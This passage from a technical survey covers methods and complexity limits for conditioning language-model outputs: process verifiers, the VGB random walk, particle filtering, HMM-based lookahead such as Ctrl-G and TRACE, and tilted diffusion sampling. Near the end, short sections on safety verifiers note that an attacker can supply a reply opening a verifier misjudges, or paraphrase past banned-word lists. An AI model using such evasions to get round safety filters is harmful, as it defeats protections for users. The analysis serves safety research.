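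The advantage disappears when the user supplies the formula, because the model can no longer choose the solution first and has to find one. A scratch space of polynomial length keeps the whole computation polynomial, so the model still cannot solve SAT or invert a one-way function. A longer one could hold an exhaustive search, but the model would then have to run the search for every prompt, which training was supposed to make unnecessary. Most requests to an assistant resemble this case, because the user sets the problem.

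Hidden reasoning also makes the probability of an answer hard to compute, because it is a sum over every line of reasoning that can lead to that answer. This affects methods such as GUARD's training step, which divides by the model's probability for each output. A developer can avoid the sum by treating the reasoning and the answer as one text. If E depends only on the answer, conditioning the whole text on E also gives the answer its correct conditioned distribution.

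Conditioning can also apply to a model's reasoning. Given a question X with a known answer Y, Hu and colleagues aim to sample the reasoning Z that connects them, with probability proportional to the base model's probability of the whole text XZY. This requires filling a gap between two fixed pieces of text, and exact conditioning for that problem is #P-hard in general. They train a GFlowNet on questions with known answers but give it only the question as input, so that it can also propose reasoning for new questions.

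The method beat both supervised fine-tuning and a standard reward-maximising algorithm by 63% on integer arithmetic with a calculator tool, using 50 worked examples. It beat supervised fine-tuning by 10.9 percentage points on deciding whether a sentence is subjective, using ten labelled examples. These scores measure correct answers, not how close the sampled reasoning comes to the true conditioned distribution. But they suggest that a network can learn from a few conditioned examples and apply the result to new questions, at least where those questions are similar to the old ones and have short solutions.

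## How much does a checker of partial outputs help?

A developer can leave the base model as it is and train a second network to judge its unfinished outputs, instead of training a network to write conditioned text directly. A checker that scores partial outputs as well as complete ones is called a process verifier.

If a verifier gave the exact continuation probability P(E|u) for every partial output u, the sampler could condition easily by using the next-token formula. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens would take 100,000 verifier calls, however rare good outputs were. But the difficulty would then lie in computing the scores, because the score for the empty text is P(E), which is #P-hard to compute in general.

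### A perfect yes-or-no checker

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler verifier and an easier task. The verifier only determines whether some completion of a partial output satisfies the constraint. The task is to find any acceptable output that the base model could have written, whatever its probability.

Even this can be infeasible without a verifier. Suppose a base model contains a secret string of D − 1 bits. It writes D − 1 fair random bits and then a final bit. If the random bits match the secret, the final bit makes the total number of ones even. Otherwise it makes the number odd. The constraint is that the number of ones be even, so the only acceptable output is the secret with its final bit. (A string of zeros also has an even number of ones, but the base model never writes it unless the secret is all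 zeros.)

A sampler that queries the model for next bits can learn about the secret only by guessing it, and each wrong guess rules out just one candidate. Botta and colleagues put the expected number of queries at 2^(D−1) or more. Trying the candidates in random order would take about half that many on average, but the number would still grow exponentially with D. With D = 41, there are about a trillion candidates. The bound doesn't rely on P ≠ NP, because it applies to samplers that see only the model's answers. A developer who could read the secret from the weights would not need to search.

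The constraint can make the task hard even when the model is fully known. In a second construction, the base model outputs D fair coin flips, and the constraint encodes the knapsack problem of selecting numbers from a list of D whole numbers so that they add up to a target. Each bit records whether the corresponding number is selected. For the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 and the target 18, only 0101 is acceptable. Checking a selection only requires adding up its numbers, but finding an acceptable one is NP-hard when the numbers have many digits. A perfect process verifier would make the search easy, but its answer for the empty string determines whether a solution exists, so computing that answer is NP-hard too.

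A perfect checker of partial outputs can greatly reduce the number of tokens a developer has to draw. Suppose the base model writes D fair bits and only the string of zeros is acceptable. Rejection sampling takes D·2^D token draws on average. A sampler that redraws each token until the checker accepts it averages two draws per token, or 2D in total. For D = 20, this reduces the average from about 21 million draws to 40.

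The accepted outputs can still have the wrong probabilities. Botta and colleagues prove this with the constraint that at least one of D fair bits be 0. The checker rejects only a final 1 that follows D − 1 other 1s, because before the last bit, a later 0 could still satisfy the constraint. For D = 3, the sampler generates 110 with probability 1/4 and each of the other six acceptable strings with probability 1/8, whereas the conditioned distribution gives all seven probability 1/7.

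That error is small, but a yes-or-no checker causes a large error when one opening nearly always leads to a good ending and another almost never does, because it accepts both openings. To correct this, a checker has to estimate how likely each opening is to end well.

### Small errors add up over long outputs

Developers usually train such a verifier by sampling complete texts from the base model, testing them, and fitting a network to predict each result from the first part of the text. Rohatgi and colleagues examine what happens when a sampler treats the verifier's estimates as exact.

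In the earlier example of H random letters from a, b and c, conditioned on containing no c, a and b should be equally likely at every step. If the verifier overrates each partial output that ends in a by a factor of 1+ε and is otherwise exact, the sampler writes a with probability (1+ε)/(2+ε), or about 1/2 + ε/4. Over H letters, it writes about εH/4 too many a's on average. The standard deviation of the number of a's is about √H/2, so the excess is about ε√H/2 standard deviations. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is therefore of order ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1.

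With ε = 0.1, a text of 100 letters contains 52.4 a's on average instead of 50, and the distance is about 0.19. A text of 10,000 letters contains 5,238 on average instead of 5,000, which is almost five standard deviations too many, and the distance is 0.98. Errors in different directions would not cancel out, because the KL divergence is a sum over tokens and each term depends on the square of the error.

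In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound of the same form for graded scores. The bound is a constant times the square root of the mean squared errors in the logarithms of the values, summed over all steps. An error of ε at each of H steps again gives ε√H, times the constant. For scores between 0 and R, the constant is half of exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1 it is about 11,000, so the bound is informative only if the errors are very small or the tilting is weak.

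A verifier whose scores lag one token behind can give the sampler no guidance. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the base model writes 0 and 1 with equal probability, while the target distribution makes each bit 1 about 73% of the time. The verifier scores each partial output with the correct value for the text before its last token. Every estimate is within a factor of two of the truth, but all possible next tokens get the same score, so the sampler still writes 0 and 1 with equal probability.

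Neither failure occurs if the estimates are consistent, meaning that they are the exact values for some other way of scoring complete outputs. The value of each partial output then equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and errors do not grow with length. Training a network to fit each value separately does not guarantee consistent estimates.

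Keeping only the highest-valued partial outputs, as beam search does, can fail even when the values are exact. Suppose the base model writes 20 fair bits. An output that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. An output that starts with 1 always gets about 0.002, which is twice the average reward for outputs that start with 0. Beam search that keeps 512 or fewer candidates therefore discards every text that starts with 0 and gets a reward of about 0.002. Sampling in proportion to reward gets the full reward a third of the time.

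### A sampler that can delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, can undo its choices. It treats the possible texts as a tree, with the empty text at the root, complete outputs at the leaves, and a branch from each partial output to every one-token extension. The sampler walks randomly around this tree. At a partial output u, it gives each possible move a weight, where V̂ is the verifier's estimate:

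- Adding token a has weight P(a|u) · V̂(ua).
- Deleting the last token has weight V̂(u).

It then picks a move with probability proportional to its weight. (In the version used for the proofs, it also stays where it is half the time.)

With exact values, the weights for adding a token sum to the value of u, so the walk is equally likely to go forward or back. The walk becomes more likely to delete the last token if the verifier has overrated it. In the example with a's and b's, when ε = 0.1, the walk deletes a final a 51.2% of the time and a final b 48.8%. A late verifier also becomes useful, because the walk can still delete a token when that token's score arrives.

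These corrections cancel the verifier's errors exactly in the long run. If we multiply all the weights at each partial output u by P(u), the move from u to ua and the move back both have weight P(ua)V̂(ua). A walk whose moves have the same weight in both directions visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A complete output x has only one connection, with weight P(x) times its final score. So if final scores are exact, complete outputs appear in the right proportions, whatever errors the verifier makes on partial ones.

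Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum devised this walk in 1989 for a uniform base distribution and a yes-or-no condition. They used approximate counts of solutions in place of values. Unlike the forward-only method of Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, the walk samples nearly perfectly even when the counts are off by a polynomial factor. Rohatgi and colleagues extend it to any autoregressive base model and any non-negative weights.

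The main theorem assumes that final scores are exact and that every estimate is within a factor of 1+ε of the true value. A run then takes about H²(1+ε)⁴ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, and ends at a complete output with probability at least 1/(8(1+ε)H). When it does, the output comes from a distribution very close to the target. The number of steps grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks.

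With exact values, the connections at each of the H levels have the same total weight, so the walk spends about 1/(2H) of its time at complete outputs. A walk that moves forward or back at random needs about H² steps to travel H levels. For 1,000 tokens and estimates within a factor of two, a run takes about 16 million steps and is guaranteed at least a 1 in 16,000 chance of producing a complete output. Repeating runs until one succeeds takes about H³ steps in total. A modified walk that waits longer at complete outputs reduces the total to about H². This is slow, but rejection sampling can need 2^1000 draws for a 1,000-token text.

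### How accurate must the estimates be?

A trained verifier will be badly wrong about some partial outputs, so it is unrealistic to bound every error. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker theorem that bounds only average errors and no longer requires final scores to be exact. At each length, the ratio of the estimated value to the true value, and its inverse, must each average at most 1+ε over the partial outputs that the conditioned model would produce.

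The guarantee is also weaker. VGB gives every output at least δ/(48H(1+ε)²) of its target probability, except for outputs that make up a share δ of the target distribution. With H = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and ε close to zero, even an output covered by the guarantee could be 480,000 times too rare. The number of steps grows like H⁵/δ⁴, which here is 10¹⁹. Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents, and the theorem matters because it shows that polynomial time is enough even when the checker occasionally makes large errors.

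Ordinary training limits a verifier's average error over the base model's partial outputs, which is provably not enough. Suppose the base model writes 100 fair bits, and the target distribution requires the first 50 to be zeros and gives one secret ending half the total probability. A verifier could be exact for the first 50 bits and contain no information about the secret after that. Its average error over the base model's text would be about 10⁻¹⁵, because the base model almost never starts with 50 zeros. But every output from the target distribution does, and a sampler that relies on this verifier has to guess the secret ending among 2⁵⁰ possibilities.

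Keeping the additive errors small is not enough either, for the same reason that additive estimates of P(E) are useless for rare events. The problem becomes manageable if the errors are at most ε·P(E) and the developer knows P(E). The developer can then add ε·P(E) to every estimate, which satisfies the average condition with 2ε in place of ε.

For tilted distributions, training might instead achieve a small mean squared error in the logarithms of the values. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this can also fail, even when the error is small on text from both the base model and the target. A rare, large error in a logarithm barely changes the mean squared error but means an enormous error in the value.

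### Tests with trained verifiers

Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on balanced bracket strings in which 80% of the brackets were square. They gave it a prompt made only of round brackets, which it completed correctly 2.8% of the time. They trained a verifier on 10,000 completions of this prompt and generated 3,000 new completions with each method, without an exact final test.

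| Method | Correct | Distinct correct outputs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token by token with the verifier's scores | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of eight candidate tokens at each step | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Choosing the best candidate gave the most correct answers but little variety. VGB combined high accuracy with the most variety. Adding momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, removed most of the extra steps.

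Another test used exact final scores and 12 unusual openings. VGB matched the correct distribution of bracket positions better than token-by-token sampling on all 12, with an average error of 0.25 instead of 0.39. However, rejection sampling of whole outputs has no error and took about 604 steps on average. VGB took 416, which is a modest reduction of about a third on 17-token outputs. The reduction should be far larger on long outputs, but the outputs tested were too short to show whether trained verifiers stay accurate enough there. The experiments also stopped each walk at the first complete output, which is faster than the procedure in the theorem but can bias the result.

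VGB can help even without a trained verifier. When asked for a sentence without the letter "e", the base model succeeded 6 times in 10,000. Blocking tokens that contain an "e" led it to misspell "hamburgers" as "hamburgars". VGB used a fixed guess at the chance of a later mistake, and another language model judged its sentences more coherent than those produced by blocking.

Botta and colleagues earlier tested a simpler rule. When a trained verifier rejects the text, the rule deletes the last few tokens and replaces them with the base model's most probable ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote test cases for Python functions, the rule raised the share of requested cases that were correct and distinct from 66.0% to 71.4%. A hand-written perfect verifier reached only 71.9%, so most of the remaining failures came from the base model and the deletion rule.

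### Keeping many partial outputs at once

Sequential Monte Carlo, also called particle filtering, uses a verifier without deleting tokens. It keeps N partial outputs, or particles, and repeats three steps:

1. It extends each particle by one token from the base model.
2. It weights each particle by its new estimated value divided by its old one.
3. It draws N particles from the weighted set, so promising ones multiply and others disappear.

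Suppose half of 1,000 particles start with A, which has a value of 0.9, and half with B, which has a value of 0.1. After resampling, about 900 start with A, matching the conditioned distribution. In "twisted" versions of the method, the developer chooses or learns the value estimates so that each intermediate distribution is close to the conditioned one. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to language models.

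*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the method's error when it uses N particles. The total variation distance is at most H·√(C(1+χ)/N), where C is the token-level coverage and χ measures how far the verifier's intermediate distributions are from the correct ones. As in Rohatgi and colleagues' weaker theorem, the verifier's errors are weighted by how often the conditioned model would encounter them. Because the particles can run in parallel, the method needs only about H rounds, whereas VGB needs about H² sequential steps.

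For 1,000 tokens, C = 2 and perfect values, the bound requires 200 million particles to reach a distance of 0.1. The bound may be loose, but Golowich and colleagues show that standard particle filtering needs at least about √H particles even with perfect values, when plain token-by-token sampling needs only one. They remove this defect by adding a rejection step.

In their experiments, particle filtering with 32 particles beat best-of-32 on most of the problems in Math500, a mathematics benchmark. Verifiers whose estimates were closer to the true values did not lead to more correct answers, and often led to fewer, so sampling accurately and answering correctly are evidently different goals in practice. A poor verifier can also do harm. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a problem that the base model solves by majority vote, but that the sampler gets wrong because of the verifier's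 scores.

To correct an early mistake, VGB has to delete everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) instead uses a model that fills in blanks in any order, so the walk can erase and rewrite any token. The walk still needs only about H² steps when the values are correct to within a constant factor. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) extends the method to images and robot movements by adding noise and removing it again. In both cases, if the final scores are exact, errors in the intermediate scores slow the walk but do not change the distribution it approaches.

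Madhow and colleagues make learned values more efficient to use when there are too many possible next steps to list. A sampler can then use rejection sampling at each step, but this requires an upper limit on the values. A single limit for all partial outputs causes many needless rejections, so they learn a separate limit for each one and accept a small error when a value exceeds it. With a diffusion language model, this method matched the reward of best-of-n sampling with 20–40% fewer queries.

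### What a safety verifier would have to predict

For a predicate such as "contains no harmful instruction", the value of a partial output is the chance that the base model will finish it without giving one. This forecast can differ greatly from a judgement of the text so far. "Certainly, the materials you need are" contains nothing harmful, and a yes-or-no checker has to accept it because the model could still refuse in the next sentence. If the base model goes on to give the instructions 99% of the time, the value is 1%. An opening that politely declines might have a value of 99%. A classifier that only detects harmful text would score the two openings about equally, even though their values differ 99-fold.

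When the model acts as an agent, the verifier must also predict what other people and programs will do. A request to download a file may be harmless or the start of an attack, depending on what the file contains and how the model responds to it.

A developer can estimate the value of a partial output by letting the base model finish it many times and testing the results. If good completions are very rare, the estimate will usually be zero. VGB never moves to a text with an estimated value of zero, so it would miss those completions. Learning values this small takes about as much searching as rejection sampling, although the developer may need to do it only once.

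The verifier must also be accurate on text that is rare in its training data. Conditioning can make a partial output up to 1/P(E) times as common as in the base model's text, and the verifier's average error can grow by the same factor. If half of the base model's outputs are good, the average error at most doubles. If only one in a million is good, an average relative error of 0.0001% could grow to 100%. A developer could reduce the problem by collecting partial outputs from the guided sampler, measuring their values and retraining the verifier on them.

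There is some evidence that verifiers can handle unusual text. On 10,000 new bracket openings with an atypical mix of brackets, Botta and colleagues' deletion rule reduced wrong completions from 462 to 200. But they had trained the verifier on openings of the same atypical kind, so the test did not cover text unlike its training data.

An attacker can look for text that the verifier misjudges, for example by supplying the opening of the reply, and then no bound on the verifier's average error applies. If VGB has an exact test of complete outputs, it still never returns a bad one, though it may search for a very long time. Without that test, it can return any bad output that the verifier overrates.

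## Which restrictions make conditioning tractable?

Developers have to learn a verifier because they cannot compute a large language model's continuation probabilities. If a model has a small memory and checking the condition also takes little memory, a short calculation gives these probabilities exactly. Pachet and Roy place the limit of tractable conditioning at models and conditions that together need only a bounded state, which is a summary of the text so far that can take a limited number of values.

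### A chain with two tokens

In a Markov chain, each token depends only on the one before it. Suppose a chain uses the tokens a and b and starts at a. After an a, the next token is b with probability 0.1 and a with probability 0.9. After a b, a and b each have probability 0.5. The condition E is that the third token after the start is b.

The calculation works backwards from the end of the text:

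| Tokens still to write | Chance of E if the latest token is a | Chance of E if the latest token is b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.156 | not needed |

Each entry is the average of the two entries in the row above, weighted by the chain's next-token probabilities. The last row gives P(E) = 0.156. By the next-token formula, the conditioned chain writes b first with probability 0.1 × 0.30/0.156 = 0.19, compared with 0.10 in the original chain.

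Rejection sampling would also work here, taking 6.4 draws on average. But if the chain writes 1,000 tokens and every tenth one must be b, P(E) is about 10⁻⁷⁸, so rejection sampling would need about 10⁷⁸ draws on average. The backward calculation would still take only four multiplications per token.

Many conditions depend on more than the latest token. A finite automaton can check some of them by reading the text one token at a time and moving between a fixed number of states. To check for the phrase "gets cold", it needs three states: the phrase has appeared, the latest word is "gets", or neither. The backward table needs an entry for each combination of a model state and an automaton state.

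The calculation becomes infeasible if either the model or the condition needs too many memory states. In the SAT construction, the condition only concerns the text's length, but the model's memory must distinguish up to 2ᵐ assignments. In the knapsack example, the model only tosses coins, but checking the condition requires a running total. For the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 and the target 18, that total takes 20 values (0 to 18, and "too high"), so conditioning is easy. With hundred-digit numbers, the total could take about 10¹⁰⁰ values.

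### Why masking is biased

Software that makes language models produce a required format usually doesn't use continuation probabilities. At each step, it assigns zero probability to tokens that would make the condition impossible to satisfy, then rescales the other probabilities. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) calls the resulting distribution "myopic".

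In the two-token chain, this masking has no effect until the last step, because b can follow either token. The first token is therefore still b only 10% of the time:

| Text after the start | Probability with masking | Conditioned probability |
|---|---|---|
| aab | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| abb | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| bab | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| bbb | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Under masking, every output satisfies the condition, but the total variation distance between the output distribution and the conditioned distribution is 0.31. Masking overproduces aab because it does not account for how rarely b follows a.

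In ordinary text, this bias can produce abrupt endings. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, required a sentence to end with "in the park". A masking tool generated an unrelated fragment and appended the phrase, while their system, Ctrl-G, generated "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

### A smaller model that looks ahead

A large language model's next token can depend on everything before it, so the model has no small state to use in a backward table. GeLaTo, a system from Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, uses a hidden Markov model (HMM) as a stand-in. An HMM moves at random between hidden states and chooses each token with probabilities that depend on its current state. The developer trains it once on text sampled from the base model. The system then chooses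 the next token a after a partial output u with probability proportional to

P(a|u) · H(E|ua)

where H(E|ua) is the HMM's estimate of the continuation probability.

Every finished output satisfies the condition, because H(E|ua) is zero when no completion of ua can satisfy it. The output distribution is correct only if the HMM's estimates are proportional to the true continuation probabilities at each step. In the two-token chain, a stand-in model whose estimates didn't depend on context would give both possible first tokens the same score, so the result would be no better than masking.

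GeLaTo's algorithm only handles required keywords, and its work roughly doubles with each extra one because it considers every subset of them. Ctrl-G handles any condition that an automaton can check. If z is the HMM's hidden state and s the automaton's state after t tokens, the chance B of satisfying the condition is

B(t, z, s) = Σ T(z′|z) · O(w|z′) · B(t+1, z′, s′)

The sum runs over all next hidden states z′ and next tokens w. T(z′|z) is the probability of moving from z to z′, O(w|z′) is the probability of writing w in state z′, and s′ is the automaton's state after reading w. For n tokens, h hidden states and an automaton with m transitions, the computation grows as n·m·h². The table doesn't depend on the text written so far, so the system can compute it in advance.

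In a test where GPT-2 Large had to use three to five given words in a sentence, both systems succeeded every time, while FUDGE, which uses a trained classifier to look ahead, succeeded 47% of the time. In another test, models had to insert passages into stories, using required phrases and keeping to a required length. A 7-billion-parameter model with Ctrl-G always met both requirements, while GPT-4, now an old model, did so 27% of the time. Human raters gave Ctrl-G's passages an average of 3.59 out of 5 and GPT-4's 3.10. When models continued a story instead, GPT-4's text was rated higher, 4.26 to 3.96.

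For each story, Ctrl-G generated 128 candidates and kept the one to which the base model assigned the highest probability. The test therefore measured how good the stories were and whether they met the condition, not how closely Ctrl-G's output matched the conditioned distribution.

### Toxicity as a product of token weights

No small automaton can decide whether a text is toxic, so *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) simplifies the condition as well as the model. It gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights in a text to estimate the probability that the text is non-toxic. Because this product has one factor per token, the backward calculation stays exact for the hidden Markov model (HMM).

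In a test on 10,000 prompts, with 25 continuations of each by GPT-2 Large, TRACE cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 25.4% to 2.6%, or to 1.6% with a stricter setting. Generation took about 10% longer. A model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, also reached 2.6%. But this training reduced the entropy of the continuations, a measure of their variety, from 52.1 to 39.5, while with TRACE it was 52.5.

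The HMM approximates the base model rather than the conditioned one, so developers can change the condition without retraining the HMM. Building it took about 20 hours on one GPU, and fitting token weights for a new condition takes at most about ten seconds. However, conditioning is not especially difficult in this experiment. For three quarters of the prompts, none of the base model's 25 continuations was toxic, so rejection sampling with the same toxicity test would usually have needed few extra draws.

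Token weights are also a crude measure of toxicity. Their prediction error, on a standard metric, was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. They ignore word order, and because no weight exceeds 1, adding a word can never make a text score as less toxic. "Never mix bleach with ammonia" therefore cannot score as less toxic than "mix bleach with ammonia".

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li et al., 2025) proves that the information an HMM's predictions can carry about earlier text is at most the logarithm of its number of hidden states, which is 12 bits for TRACE's 4,096 states and 15 bits for Ctrl-G's 32,768. In one of the paper's examples, changing "coach" to "employee" in a sentence about someone being fired hardly affected an HMM's prediction of the next word.

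LTLA uses the language model's internal representation of the text to estimate the HMM's hidden state, then uses the HMM for the rest of the lookahead. This reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token. The bound on information still applies. On the toxicity test, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell only slightly, from 1.6% with a standard HMM to 1.5% with LTLA. Either little toxicity remained to remove, or the token weights had become the main limitation.

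### Approximating the model around one sample

Instead of training one stand-in for all texts, Ahmed and colleagues build a new one around each sample. Their method, locally constrained resampling, works as follows:

1. It draws a text from the base model, whether or not the text satisfies the condition.
2. For each position, it computes how probable every token would be if the rest of the text stayed the same. Treating the positions as independent gives a simple distribution around the sampled text.
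3. It conditions this simple distribution exactly and draws a new text from it.
4. It does this for many samples, weights the new texts to correct for the difference from the base model, and picks one in proportion to its weight.

The second step takes a lot of computation, because a twenty-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 has a million one-token variants. The third step uses a logical circuit, which for some conditions can be exponentially smaller than an automaton. Every output satisfies the condition, but the distribution of outputs approaches the correct one only as the number of samples grows.

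Ahmed and colleagues used the method to ban a list of offensive words from the outputs of Llama 3 8B. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 14.3% to 12.5% with masking and to 11.0% with resampling. For prompts that were already toxic, the share fell from 38.3% to 32.4% with masking and to 28.0% with resampling. Resampling probably did better because it also avoids openings that tend to lead to a banned word. But most of the toxicity remained, since a text can be toxic without using any word on the list.

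*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* replaces the word list with a neural classifier. For each likely next token, a second model drafts a continuation s, and the classifier gives it a score φ(s). The method then estimates the average score of similar texts as

φ(s) + ∇φ(s) · (average embedding of similar texts − embedding of s)

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the gradient ∇φ(s) describes how small changes to those numbers affect the score. Using the gradient to estimate the scores of similar texts avoids computing each one, but this linear approximation can be wrong when the score changes sharply. The method doesn't guarantee that its outputs satisfy the condition or follow the conditional distribution.

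In a test with Llama 3.2 1B and ten continuations per prompt, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 37.25% to 0.25%. With best-of-n sampling, it was 2.75%. The same classifier steered the model and scored the results, so the test could not reveal the classifier's mistakes.

| Method | Does every output satisfy the condition? | Is the distribution correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Yes | Not in general |
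| GeLaTo and Ctrl-G | Yes | Only if the HMM's estimates are correct |
| TRACE and LTLA, for toxicity | No | Only if the HMM and the token weights are correct |
| Locally constrained resampling | Yes | Only in the limit of many samples |
| Semantic probabilistic control | No | No |

### Linear and quadratic rewards for diffusion models

Diffusion models have no tokens to track, so their tractable cases depend on the form of the reward. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) studies sampling from the tilted distribution with β = 1. Each output x is a list of d numbers, such as pixel values. The paper assumes that the sampler can obtain the exact gradient of log p_σ at any point and noise level σ, where p_σ is the distribution of √(1−σ²)·x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

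A linear reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, written v·x. The gradient for the tilted distribution is then

∇ log p_σ(x; v) = v/√(1−σ²) + ∇ log p_σ(x + σ²v/√(1−σ²))

The formula works because multiplying a Gaussian by an exponential only shifts its centre and rescales it, so evaluating the original gradient once, at a shifted point, gives the tilted gradient. Sampling takes polynomial time for bounded distributions, however strong the tilt. The samples' distribution is approximate, but moving the samples a small distance on average would make it correct.

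Much of the difficulty lies in computing the gradients, which are assumed to be exact. Suppose a model writes m random bits and then a label, which is +1 if the bits satisfy a formula and −1 if they don't. A reward of m times the label is linear, and for large m it makes the label almost certain to be +1 if the formula has a solution. The sampler would then solve SAT, so computing exact gradients for this model must be hard. The samples used to train a network might never include the label +1, and the network's gradients could be accurate on average yet badly wrong at the shifted points. Moitra and colleagues leave the effect of such errors open.

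A positive quadratic reward favours values far from zero, and developers use such rewards to steer models towards rare or novel outputs. When the reward is u²/2 for a single weighted sum u = v·x, it reduces to the linear case through an identity called the Hubbard-Stratonovich transform:

exp(u²/2) = the average of exp(uz) over z drawn from a standard bell curve

The quadratic tilt is therefore a mixture of linear tilts, one for each z. The algorithm estimates the weight of each linear tilt on a grid of z values. It starts at z = 0 and moves outwards in steps small enough that samples from one tilt can be used to estimate the weight of the next. It then picks a z with probability proportional to its weight and samples from the corresponding linear tilt.

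If the reward has rank k, meaning that it uses k independent weighted sums, the grid has k dimensions. With 100 values in each dimension, the grid has 10,000 points for k = 2 and 10²⁰ for k = 10, so the method is efficient only when the rank is small. Moitra and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when the rank is not limited. They do this by translating another NP-hard problem into it, that of dividing a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible.

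A negative quadratic reward favours values close to a target, as a noisy measurement does. Gupta and colleagues' hardness result for such conditions used many measurements, but Moitra and colleagues prove that one can be enough to make conditioning hard. They use PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can add up to zero when each is given a plus or minus sign. For example, 3, 5 and 8 can, since 3 + 5 − 8 = 0.

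The base model picks d signs at random, and the reward is −(d+5) times the square of the signed total. A solution is a choice of signs with total zero, and it has weight 1. Every other choice has a total at least 1 away from zero, so its weight is at most exp(−(d+5)). There are at most 2ᵈ of these, and their combined weight is less than 0.005. If a solution exists, the tilted distribution therefore gives solutions a probability of at least 200/201. A sufficiently accurate sampler would find one more than 90% of the time, so it cannot run in polynomial time unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve NP-hard problems.

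PARTITION is hard only when the numbers have many digits. With small numbers, a table of running totals solves it, as in the knapsack example. The hard rewards therefore have exponentially large entries, which corresponds to an extremely precise measurement. The theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the magnitude of the entries. Moitra and colleagues think such an algorithm is unlikely but leave the question open. Their hardness result for positive rewards of unlimited rank does rule it out.

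### Which safety properties fit

Small automata can check rules about format and the order of actions. For example, to check the rule "never delete a file before the user confirms", an automaton only has to track whether the user has confirmed and whether the agent has already broken the rule. Masking is enough to enforce this rule because the agent breaks it at one identifiable step. Lookahead also helps the agent avoid plans that would later require a forbidden deletion, but the stand-in then has to predict the user's replies too, as a verifier does.

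Harmful instructions are much harder to detect using a small state. Whether a text contains one can depend on a substance named pages earlier, on a negation, or on several individually harmless steps that are dangerous together. Replacing this condition with a banned-word list or a set of token weights makes the calculation tractable, but any guarantee then covers only the new condition. An attacker can paraphrase the banned words, and the list may block a harmless request about how to kill a computer process. Diffusion models face the same problem. A linear reward can favour brighter images, but a weighted sum of pixels cannot determine whether an image shows violence.

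Perfectly satisfying a substitute condition may also do little to achieve the real aim. Zhang and colleagues used Ctrl-G on 293 school mathematics problems for which a model had failed to use all the given numbers. Encouraging the model to use them all raised accuracy from about 25% to 28.3%.

Developers can recover much of what these simplifications lose by using the simple model only to propose outputs and rejecting those that fail a stronger test. Kim and colleagues' GUARD method does this with a trained model. For systems such as Ctrl-G, developers can also compute the probability of each proposed text and weight the texts to correct the distribution, as long as the simple model does not make some good texts far too rare.

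## What if good behaviour cannot be checked?

Nearly every method so far, and most of the hardness proofs, rely on a quick test or score of the finished output. Much of what people mean by good behaviour has no such test, because the text alone does not determine whether the behaviour is good.

| What the property concerns | Example | What someone must compute |
|---|---|---|
| The text | "This proof passes the checker" | One run of a test on the output |
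| Its consequences | "Following this advice harms nobody" | A forecast of what happens afterwards |
| The hidden process behind it | "The author was honest" | An inference from the text to its cause |
| The policy, meaning the model's behaviour on every input | "No prompt makes the model reveal the key" | A proof that covers all inputs, or an estimate of how rare the exceptions are |

### Text and consequences

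A property can be hard to check even when it depends only on the text. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, filters outside a model cannot always distinguish harmful from harmless text.

Judging outputs by their consequences adds a second difficulty, even if a developer has a fast and accurate simulator of what happens after someone acts on an output. The developer could draw an output, simulate its effects once, and keep it if the simulation ends without harm. This sampler returns x with probability proportional to P(x) times the chance that x does no harm. An output that leads to disaster half the time therefore loses only half its weight relative to a safe one. If the sampler returns that output, acting on it still has a 50% chance of disaster, because the sampler discarded only simulated disasters.

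A better condition is that the chance of harm is below a threshold, such as one in a million. The developer then has to estimate that chance separately for every candidate output. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million simulations, all of them harmless. Deciding exactly whether a probability is above or below a threshold can be as hard as any problem in PP, the complexity class that corresponds to exact counting. The guardrail in Scientist AI uses a trained network's estimate instead of simulations, which takes far less computation but depends on the network's accuracy.

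### Observations and facts

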